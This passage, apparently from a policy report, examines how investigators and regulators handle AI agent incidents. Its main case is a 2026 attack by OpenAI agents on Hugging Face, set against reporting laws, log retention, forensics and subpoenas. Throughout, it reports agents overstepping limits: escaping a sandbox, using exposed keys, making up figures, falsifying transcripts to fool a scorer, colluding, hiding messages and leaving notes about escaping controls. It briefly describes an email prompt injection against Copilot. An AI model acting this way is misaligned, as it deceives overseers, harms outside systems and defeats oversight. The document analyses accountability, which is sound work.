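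On 16 September it published its framework and six reports. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Any employee can now flag a case, though senior safety staff decide whether to investigate and publish it. The reports included these cases:

- A model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its own work, so that it would disregard its normal limits. OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing.
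- A model asked for earnings figures used access keys that it had found exposed online. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up.
- In April 2026, agents that were supposed to work only with local files shared them through a public hosting site, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

Outsiders might eventually have found the uploaded files, but they could not have found the edited summaries, which never left OpenAI's systems. This is the best argument for disclosure by developers, and it holds even if outsiders become very good at searching the web.

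OpenAI warned that the six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face attack on the slow track. OpenAI's framework is better than publishing nothing, but the company still decides what to publish. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also been slow, reporting cases months after they happened.

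### Reporting duties

A legal duty to report could remove some of this discretion. The table lists five such duties relevant to AI systems. Most of them require a report only after serious harm has happened.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", meaning one of the most capable models | Without undue delay; the EU's voluntary code of practice adds limits of 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
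| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, such as one used in recruitment | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases, such as disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Mostly 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, meaning one trained with very large amounts of computing | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour cases | 1 January 2026 |
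| New York's RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident", defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles | A crash in which an automated driving system, or an advanced driver-assistance system, was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, with a listed result such as a death or a trip to hospital | 5 days; monthly for less serious crashes of driverless vehicles | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | June 2021; current terms date from June 2025 |

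The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the start dates for Article 73 are later than the Act first provided. Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect an investigation.

The wiki case does not clearly fall under the reporting duty in Article 55. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hours of clean-up on an old wiki would be hard to classify as serious harm to property. The Act also exempts most research and testing on models before their release, so OpenAI could argue that the duty did not apply if the agents ran on an unreleased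 model. Yet on 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, though it would not say when the report had arrived.

Nolan attributes deadlines of 15 days and 2 days to Article 55, but they come from the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. If the duty applied and OpenAI became aware on 21 June, when its addresses first visited the wiki, the 15-day limit would have run out on 6 July, two months before the public learned of the case. The Commission's confirmation therefore does not show whether OpenAI told it promptly or only after reporters started asking. OpenAI may have reported as a precaution, so the report does not prove that it was obliged to make one.

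Article 73 would not have covered the case even if it had been in force, because looking up public statistics is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

The wiki agents' conduct probably does not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, though the argument is closer than it looks. The law lists four kinds of incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights and the other from loss of control of the model. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The wiki agents did get round a control, but OpenAI could say that they broke a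 rule without deceiving anyone, and that cheating on lookup questions does not make a catastrophe more likely. A state lawyer could reply that agents that hide messages from their developer and protect them from deletion are practising dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's argument is probably stronger under the current law.

New York's law had not taken effect, and its similar definition would probably lead to the same answer. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events, and he wants lawmakers to expand them. The crash-reporting order does not apply to wikis, but its trigger is a better model. A manufacturer has to check whether the system was on and what happened next, but does not have to decide whether its software was at fault or whether the crash revealed a wider danger.

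A similar rule for agents could require companies to report whenever an agent wrote to, logged in to or disrupted an outside system without authorisation. It would have covered the wiki case, and OpenAI could not have withheld it by classifying it as research. The objection is that there would be too many reports, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations. The crash order deals with this by letting companies report minor crashes monthly, and an AI rule could allow the same for wiki spam.

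The public might still learn little about incidents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries. The Commission has not published OpenAI's report. Confidentiality can encourage companies to be frank, and it protects victims who have not yet fixed a weakness. But outsiders cannot correct a report they never see, and the authority may have no other account of what happened.

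### Cruise's account of its 2023 crash

The crash-reporting order has an objective trigger and a short deadline, but a company can still file a dishonest report. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

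Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the order then required. The report described the impact but left out the dragging. A reader would have concluded that a human driver had caused an accident that a driverless car could not avoid. The dragging was the most important part for safety, because it happened after the car's software failed to recognise that somebody was underneath.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Staff had planned to play the full video at the meetings without commentary, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the end of it, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive the regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise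 admitted in an agreement with the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging, which Cruise had omitted, because another government agency had better information and shared it. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. A report on an AI agent's behaviour would be harder to check in this way, because the evidence of what happened in a developer's test may exist only on the developer's machines, whereas a crash has a victim, witnesses and a video.

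A one-day report can reasonably leave out facts that a company has not yet established, but Cruise's staff already knew about the dragging. A rule could guard against such omissions by requiring the underlying record, such as a car's full video, along with the summary. For an AI agent, the record would be the transcripts and network logs, with a statement of what the developer had left out.

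## Preserving records and testing whether they can be trusted

Requiring a company to hand over transcripts and network logs is useful only if the company has kept them and they are accurate. Investigators of the July attack had to work with some OpenAI records that were incomplete and others that agents had falsified.

### What to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* groups the records that investigators need under three headings.

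| Type of record | What to keep | What investigators cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it: the developer's and user's instructions, web pages and other material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions, all with times and identifiers | Whether something the agent read set off the behaviour |
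| System records | The exact model version and settings, the surrounding code, and a log of changes to each version, including its training data and methods | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
| Tool records | Which tools the agent had, how it got access to them, what it asked them to do, what they returned, and any errors | Whether the agent misused a tool or the tool failed |

Investigators need the full inputs because a failure often begins with something the agent read. In 2025 researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but its public notices did not explain how the model had processed the email. Outsiders could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised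 them and complied anyway, and the two faults probably need different repairs.

Exact times matter too. The July transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent looked up the time. To check the method, they hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring ones, repeating this about 139,000 times. The typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours, which is enough to put events in the wrong order. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes. The method worked well, but it would have been unnecessary if the transcripts had recorded the time of each action.

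The settings to keep include the random numbers that a model uses to choose its words. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows why with an invented agent that takes four steps, two of them irrelevant. In the other two, the agent looks something up and then acts on it, following what it found nine times out of ten. To measure how much a step mattered, an investigator changes it and reruns the later steps. If the rerun uses fresh random numbers, changing the irrelevant first step lowers the outcome score by 0.5, as much as changing the lookup does, because the lookup comes out differently in the rerun. If the rerun uses the original random numbers, the irrelevant step's effect drops to zero and the lookup's stays at 0.5.

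Even this can mislead, because in about one run in ten the agent does the opposite of what it found. The lookup's direct effect on the outcome then cancels out its effect through the later action, so the decisive step also scores zero. An investigator should therefore not rule out a step after one replay. Mahale tested the method only on small invented chains. Rerunning a commercial model with the same random numbers may also still give different output.

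### How long to keep it

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation becomes necessary. They could also keep logs for longer where agents handle money, use people's accounts or see dangerous material. When the paper came out in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies.

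An extension helps only if somebody notices the harm before the first retention period ends. An agent got into the Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August. Under a 30-day limit, the company could have deleted the transcript on 18 July, before anyone knew there was something to investigate.

The EU AI Act sets a longer minimum. According to Mahale, companies must keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, and technical documentation for ten years. An authority that opens a case after two years might find a full description of the system's design but no record of what the system did when the harm occurred. The duty to build in logging does not apply to most high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will set minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits.

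OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which they do not store inputs and outputs unless the law requires it. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this, and every extra month of storage exposes private conversations to theft or misuse. But if an agent causes harm under one of these agreements, the developer may have no logs to give an investigator. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests strict eligibility rules, which would reduce misuse but would not help anyone reconstruct an incident. Developers could require these customers to keep their own logs for a fixed period. The records would then stay with the organisation that already holds the private data, and an investigator would know whom to ask.

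### What investigators can learn at each level of access

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigators by their level of access. White-box investigators can examine the model's internals and training records, grey-box investigators can examine the logs and other records of a product in use, and black-box investigators can examine only the system's inputs and outputs.

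Their invented example involves a financial advice firm that uses an agent built on another company's model. Over several weeks the agent starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and then it makes an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have planted bad examples in the data used to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular job) or a false entry in the documents the agent consults. The cause could also be hidden instructions, a model update or weak controls on transactions.

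| | Developer (white box) | Advice firm (grey box) | Regulator (black box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects | Weights, fine-tuning data and training settings | Prompts, logs, customer history, the agent's document store and records of tool use | Reported outputs and whatever the firm provides |
| Preserves | Signed copies of the weights and data | A frozen copy of the document store and time-stamped logs | Transcripts and a reported version number, for a model that has since changed |
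| Finds | A link between the behaviour and planted fine-tuning examples | That the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and that the transaction checks ran as configured | That the harmful advice was systematic, but not whether it came from the model or its inputs |
| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

Because the incident is invented, these grades illustrate the argument rather than test it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet tried their method across a set of real investigations. The July attack fits their method fairly well, though. Hugging Face's staff could see what the agents did to the company's systems but not which model was responsible. METR's investigators had transcripts but no weights. OpenAI had everything, including the training records.

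The grades also don't measure whether the investigator is willing to report what it finds. The developer has the best access and usually the most to lose, so its finding deserves high confidence only if someone else can check it. In the example, the developer might prefer to blame the firm's document store. The firm's test of the suspect document would then be the best evidence against that claim, even though the firm has less access.

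The regulator's problem would remain even if everyone were honest, because the model will have changed by the time it tests the agent. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose that developers produce a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties each output to the exact model version, settings and documents behind it. There is no standard way to do this yet.

Some evidence disappears much faster than the rest. The contents of a chip's memory may last for less time than one request takes. The complete input to the model and the traffic between an agent and its tools are lost unless somebody was already recording them. Logs, document stores and the agent's saved notes last longer but can change. Weights and training data last longest. Investigators should therefore first collect whatever will disappear soonest, even if it is less informative. The longest-lasting evidence is often the best for explaining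 causes, but the developer usually holds it, out of reach of the people who first noticed the harm.

### Testing the July records

METR's investigators checked OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' message board. The board's 1.2 million entries came from a larger copy of about 20 million. Most of the 1.2 million were fragments of roughly 6,000 files that agents had split up to share, and about 63,000 were separate messages. The investigators examined the rest of the copy with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that agents had not written those entries to communicate.

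OpenAI's later set of 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for the board's name, contained 1,074 from the unreleased prototype and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding the first 285 or so gave the investigators about 1,300 different transcripts, so roughly 100 of the original ones were missing from the later set. Some of these may have come from other dates or never mentioned the board. Investigators who can get results from more than one search should keep them all.

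In their final sample of 100 messages, the investigators could not trace seven to an exact action, but they found the likely writer of six of those seven. Most of the missing actions fell in gaps where a transcript ended early or a reset of the agent's working environment had wiped its recent activity. Wijk and colleagues concluded that their collection of transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, although the transcripts record somewhat less of that activity.

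With a sample of 100, the true share that could be traced might be anywhere from about 86 to 97 per cent. A separate estimate, that resets had erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity, fits that range. The tracing was also imperfect, since in the earlier sample OpenAI's more careful search found the writers of six of the 15 messages about the attack, twice as many as the investigators had. Tracing errors can make a collection look less complete than it is, if matches are missed, or more complete, if matches are false.

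The test could not find agents that never used the board. Some agents exchanged files through an outside service or through Hugging Face's own datasets, although the investigators think these channels carried a small minority of the communication. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package server. The investigators had no reason to doubt this figure but did not check it carefully.

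Besides the missing records, at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7 per cent, contained falsified entries that did not match what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but it would be hard to detect. Their search also missed at least one known case, so 96 is a minimum.

The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, which they wrongly assumed would read their transcripts. The investigators saw only rare, weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. But a false entry can mislead an investigator even if the agent didn't intend it to.

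The broad account of the attack does not depend on any single transcript, because hundreds of agents took part and left messages about it. A claim about what one agent did is less certain, so investigators should look for a second record that the agent could not easily have changed. Hugging Face's own log could be that record for actions against its systems.

The agents' written reasoning may be safer from tampering. The investigators searched for agents planning to manipulate it and found none. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* warns that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision, so even an untampered record can be a poor explanation of an agent's actions.

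### Using AI models to analyse the evidence

The investigators' analysis agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced well over a thousand pages. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries, and the investigators discovered them only when they followed up its results. Estimates also changed with the instructions. A strict search found that at least 20 per cent of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches put the figure at around 50 per cent.

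Asking the same model for a second opinion did not help much. The first agent had played down an attempt on a private Hugging Face repository. When the investigators had a second agent review the attempt, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because the attacking agent had the approval of the others on the message board, an excuse that a person would be unlikely to accept.

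A harder problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol had also run some of the agents in the attack, and those agents cooperated in conduct they recognised as out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. They also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents colluding could make the model more likely to collude itself. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught any.

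The errors they did find seem more likely to be ordinary mistakes, since the model made similar ones in other work. But an investigator who has to defend findings in court will be asked why a model involved in the incident selected the evidence. Using a model from another developer would be easier to defend, and Hugging Face's staff showed that an open-weight model can do some of this work on the victim's own machines. Investigators could also add transcripts with known answers to the collection and count how many the model reports correctly. That would measure how often it makes mistakes, though a model that recognised the test could behave differently on the other transcripts.

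The investigators say that a similar inquiry would not have been feasible in six days without AI. They are still less confident in their account than in investigations small enough to do by hand.

### Preservation demands

The letter that 15 states sent to OpenAI on 3 August was also a preservation demand, a request to keep records before anyone has to hand them over. It asked the company to take immediate steps to keep everything potentially relevant (State attorneys general, 2026). MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that this included records of any other accounts or services the agents had used in the intrusion. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that the states also wanted any notes an agent had left, apparently for future versions of itself, about escaping OpenAI's controls.

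Forkast reports that the demand extended beyond the attack to unreleased models, safety policies and testing procedures, and warned that OpenAI could face sanctions if it failed to keep the records. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that the states asked the company to protect employees from retaliation. This protection matters because staff testimony is also evidence, and because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two months later for reasons that remain in dispute.

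American companies generally have to keep relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and courts can penalise them for losing those records. After receiving the letter, OpenAI could hardly claim not to expect one. Three weeks later, Alabama subpoenaed the company's records of safety protocols and model behaviour, Scripps News reported.

A preservation demand cannot recover records that no longer exist. By 3 August the shortest-lived evidence was gone, and the message board survived because OpenAI had copied it two weeks earlier. The states could not have named the wiki posts, which became public a month later. Investigators should send a new demand when they learn of another episode, and send separate demands to cloud providers and other third parties that hold records. They should name the model versions, dates and systems they want covered, because otherwise a developer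 with petabytes of records will decide for itself what is potentially relevant.

### Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act

Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act requires a limited form of preservation. A provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it, and during the investigation must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

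The provider must notify the authorities of the change but does not need their agreement, so it could tell them and retrain the model the same day. The paragraph also does not specify which records the provider must use in its investigation, a gap that Mahale criticises. A better rule would require providers to save a copy of the system before altering it. Banning changes would be a mistake, because providers need to be able to repair a dangerous system quickly.

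Mahale argues that Article 73(6) has applied since 2 August 2026, because the law that delayed the high-risk rules did not postpone the chapter containing it. But that law did delay the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so Article 73(6) may have little practical effect until those rules start to apply in December 2027. It would not have covered the prototype behind the July attack in any case, since that was a research model and not a high-risk product.

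### The sealed prototype

OpenAI encrypted the prototype and locked it away, which preserved the most important piece of evidence but also stopped anybody from experimenting on it.

Investigators can normally both preserve evidence and examine it. Police who seize a computer can keep the original disk untouched and examine a copy, and a developer can copy a model's weights in the same way. OpenAI's stronger reason for locking the prototype was probably safety, because in July its agents had got out of a test environment it thought was isolated.

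That caution made sense in the first weeks, but it becomes harder to defend the longer the cause of the prototype's behaviour remains unsettled. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests secure programmes that let investigators use a model on the developer's premises. Investigators could start by running the prototype on machines with no outside connection, on tasks that do not involve hacking. The agents on the German wiki broke their limits while looking up facts, so harmless tasks can still be informative.

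OpenAI could also make the sealed copy easier to trust by giving a regulator a hash of the weights now. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so investigators could later confirm that nobody had altered the model since then. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that developers record a hash of the weights. Investigators would still need evidence that this was the model used in July. They would also need a copy of the code, settings and test environment, because the weights alone would not recreate the conditions of the attack. Finally, they would need to know how long OpenAI intends to keep the encrypted weights and who holds the key.

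## Powers to compel the developer

Outsiders won't learn how long OpenAI plans to keep the sealed prototype, or who holds the key, unless the company chooses to tell them or someone with legal authority compels it to. The table lists the main instruments, roughly in order of force.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What it reaches | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Anyone | Whatever the company decides to send | None in law |
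| Order for a special report | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Written answers about a company's business | A daily penalty of a few hundred dollars; a court order |
| Request under Article 91 of the EU AI Act | The European Commission | Documents and information about general-purpose models | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Subpoena or civil investigative demand | US attorneys general, the FTC, committees of Congress | Existing documents, testimony and often written answers | Usually a court order, then punishment for contempt; Congress can also seek prosecution |
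| Section 21 notice | The chair of a British statutory inquiry | Documents, testimony, and things to examine or test | A fine of up to £1,000 or a short prison term; a High Court order |
| Summons | A committee of the Australian Parliament | Documents and testimony | Up to six months in prison or a fine of A$5,000; A$25,000 for a company |
| Model evaluation under Article 92 | The European Commission | The model itself | The same fines as for Article 91 |
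| Court order | A judge | Evidence relevant to a case, and the company's future conduct | Punishment for contempt; the judge can also treat disputed facts as proved |

### Letters

A company can choose how much to disclose in response to a letter. In their letter of 3 August, the 15 states also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show that it ran them responsibly, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026). OpenAI had no legal duty to comply. The demand mattered only because the states could take stronger action, as Alabama did three weeks later.

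Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's letters to Sam Altman were no more binding. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* notes that they came from members of a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. One advantage of a letter is that a member of the minority party, such as Blumenthal, can send it without anyone's agreement.

A company that does reply commits a federal crime if it knowingly makes a materially false statement to an agency or to an authorised congressional investigation. But it can lawfully answer only six questions out of 16, or answer all of them vaguely.

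### Binding requests for information

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act allows the FTC to order companies to file written reports about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. The FTC mostly uses this power to study an industry. In September 2025, for example, it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The power suits questions such as how often every large developer's agents escape their limits. It is less useful for finding out who did what in a particular incident, because the company writes the answers.

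Article 91 of the AI Act gives the European Commission an equivalent power. The Commission can require providers of general-purpose models to hand over the documentation the Act obliges them to keep, along with any further information needed to check their compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and set a deadline, and its staff may discuss the request with the company beforehand. The Commission sent its first requests in August 2026, the month it gained the power to fine companies for ignoring them.

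Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for refusing a request for information or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission doesn't need a court order to impose the fine, although the company can challenge it in the EU's courts. In the United States, a company that thinks a subpoena is unlawful can usually wait for a judge to rule on it before it risks a penalty, whereas a company that refuses a request from the Commission risks a fine before any court has considered its objection.

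Article 91 may not cover the prototype behind the July attack. OpenAI could rely on the Act's exemption for research on unreleased models, as it could with the reporting duty in Article 55. The Commission could reply that it needs the prototype's records to judge how OpenAI manages the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market, because agents running on both models took part in the attack. That seems a reasonable reading of Article 91's phrase "any additional information", but the Commission would have to defend it.

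National authorities have a similar power over high-risk systems under Article 21. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must supply the documents that show its system meets the Act's requirements and give access to the automatic logs it controls. As with Article 73, authorities will have little use for this power until December 2027.

### State subpoenas to OpenAI

Alabama published the subpoena it announced on 24 August. The state relied on section 8-19-9 of its legal code, part of a consumer protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The 16 requests in *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) cover much of what OpenAI kept out of the METR and Redwood investigation.

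| Subject | METR and Redwood's terms | Alabama's subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Excluded | Included, because the subpoena covers any unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents during July |
| Other incidents | Excluded | Included, with no start date |
| How staff discovered the attack | Excluded | Included |
| Safeguards | Only which ones OpenAI had switched off | All safety measures for the tests, and any concerns about missing ones |
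| Training of the prototype | Excluded | Probably included, through a request for all materials about the "pre-release AI model" |

Alabama also told OpenAI to account for any relevant document that no longer exists, including who destroyed it, when and why. OpenAI must list every document it withholds as privileged, add new material as it finds it, and supply a sworn statement with its response. These instructions make it harder to leave out an awkward record unnoticed.

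Alabama wants OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. Investigators need to speak to those people, but OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics to answer. That list would make it easier to retaliate against them, and the 15 states had asked the company to protect employees from retaliation. Alabama could get much the same information by demanding the complaints themselves and giving staff a confidential way to come forward.

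OpenAI can dispute whether a consumer law covers the attack, since it is hard to see how a break-in at Hugging Face deceived anyone in Alabama. The state has a better argument about OpenAI's public statements on safety, which Alabama consumers may have relied on. When the subpoena arrived, OpenAI told CNN that it would share a technical report with the relevant authorities after its review, Scripps News reported. OpenAI published the report two days later. A company's own report can help investigators, but it does not replace the records they demanded.

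California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI five weeks later, as announced in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the subpoena was part of an inquiry into the attack and other incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. The attorney general normally issues such subpoenas under sections 11180 onwards of the state's Government Code, which let the heads of state departments demand evidence and ask a court to enforce the demand.

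Bonta may have further leverage. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. If OpenAI broke those commitments, California could rely on the agreement without having to show that a general consumer law covers agents in a laboratory.

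The California Attorney General alleges that, in response to the subpoena, OpenAI sent only some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside organisations, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

Bonta sued 47 days after announcing the subpoena. Companies often answer a large subpoena in instalments over several months, so OpenAI may have been slow rather than defiant. But by the end of September it had notified more than 100 organisations, so it must have kept some kind of list. Sending that list would have been much easier than collecting every document behind it. The investigation did lead OpenAI to admit that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times.

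Delaware's subpoena also followed the attack, as Baker reported, but OpenAI was answering others unrelated to it. In April Florida announced subpoenas about users who threaten to harm themselves or others, alongside a criminal investigation (GigaLaw's *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats*). In June a group of states, with New York and Colorado among the leaders, demanded documents about user data, children's safety and advertising, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. A state can't easily use a subpoena about advertising to investigate an escaped agent, so the attack required new subpoenas.

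### The FTC's demands

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it uses in consumer protection cases. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC sought documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other organisations later. These details come from one unnamed source.

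CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and their focus on possible consumer protection violations, but declined to say more. It also says the FTC could compel the companies to testify before Congress. This appears to be a mistake, because the FTC can compel testimony in its own investigations, but only Congress can compel it before Congress.

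The interest in marketing material suggests how the FTC might build a case. Its general authority covers unfair or deceptive practices, so its lawyers can compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew. An agent's conduct in an internal test would then matter mainly if it contradicted a public claim or injured consumers. Such an inquiry might never establish why the agents behaved as they did.

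A company can petition the FTC's commissioners to narrow or cancel a demand, usually within 20 days. Petitions generally become public, which is one reason most companies prefer to negotiate with the staff. If negotiations fail, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, Curi reports, so the companies deal with him as both an investigator and an AI policymaker.

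### Subpoenas from Congress

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject Congress could legislate on. Many House chairmen can issue subpoenas alone, while a Senate chairman usually needs the agreement of the senior minority member or a committee vote. Hawley and Blumenthal belong to different parties but want much the same records from OpenAI, so a subpoena is more plausible here than in most partisan disputes.

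Enforcement is slow. The full House or Senate can vote to refer a refusal for prosecution, and contempt of Congress carries up to a year in prison, but federal prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order compliance. It did so against Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified advertising site Backpage, who defied a subpoena issued in October 2015. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August, about ten months after the subpoena.

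### British inquiry notices and Australian summonses

A British public inquiry normally begins by requesting evidence in writing. If that fails, the chair of an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can issue a section 21 notice, which requires a person to give evidence or produce documents. The Post Office Horizon inquiry lacked this power until June 2021, so participation was voluntary until then. In July 2023, after the Post Office had repeatedly disclosed documents late, the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, said he would use section 21 notices for future requests to it.

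The recipient of a notice can tell the chair that it is unable to comply or that the demand is unreasonable, and the chair decides. After that, the only recourse is to ask a court to review the decision. The Cabinet Office did this in 2023, when the chair of the Covid-19 inquiry demanded Boris Johnson's unredacted WhatsApp messages. The department argued that many were irrelevant. The High Court ruled that a notice was still valid if it covered some irrelevant documents, and that the department should raise its objections with the chair.

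The fine for refusing to comply with a notice is trivial to a large AI company, so the threat of prison for an individual or of a High Court order matters more. The larger obstacle is that nobody can issue a notice until a minister has set up a statutory inquiry.

Each house of Australia's parliament gives its committees the power to call for people and documents without a minister's permission, and the house can punish a refusal as contempt. In practice, committees invite witnesses and seldom issue a summons. The 6 October hearing on the Medicare portal took place under this system, in which invited witnesses attend voluntarily.

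An Australian Senate committee can threaten even a voluntary witness with contempt. In April 2024, Brad Banducci, chief executive of the supermarket company Woolworths, kept avoiding a question about the company's profits, and the committee's chair warned him that he could be held in contempt and face up to six months in prison. Such a threat is less convincing when the executive is overseas, for example in San Francisco.

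### Inspection and model testing

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test general-purpose models itself when information from the company is not enough to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks from the most capable models. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its API or by other technical means, including access to source code.

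For GPT-5.6 Sol, that could amount to the inquiry METR wanted, with experts OpenAI did not choose. For the prototype, the Commission would face the same argument about unreleased models as under Article 91, as well as the company's safety objection.

National authorities will have separate inspection powers over high-risk systems. Under Article 74, a provider must give them full access to the documentation and the data used to train and test the system. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the requirements and other tests and audits have proved insufficient. The drafters evidently regarded code as the most sensitive item, but much of an AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, which Article 74 does not mention.

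British inquiries have an older power that might reach further, because a section 21 notice can require someone to produce "any other thing" for inspection, examination or testing. Parliament presumably had physical objects in mind, and a court would have to decide whether a model's weights qualify. The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise to run such tests, but it cannot compel a developer to provide a model and relies on voluntary agreements.

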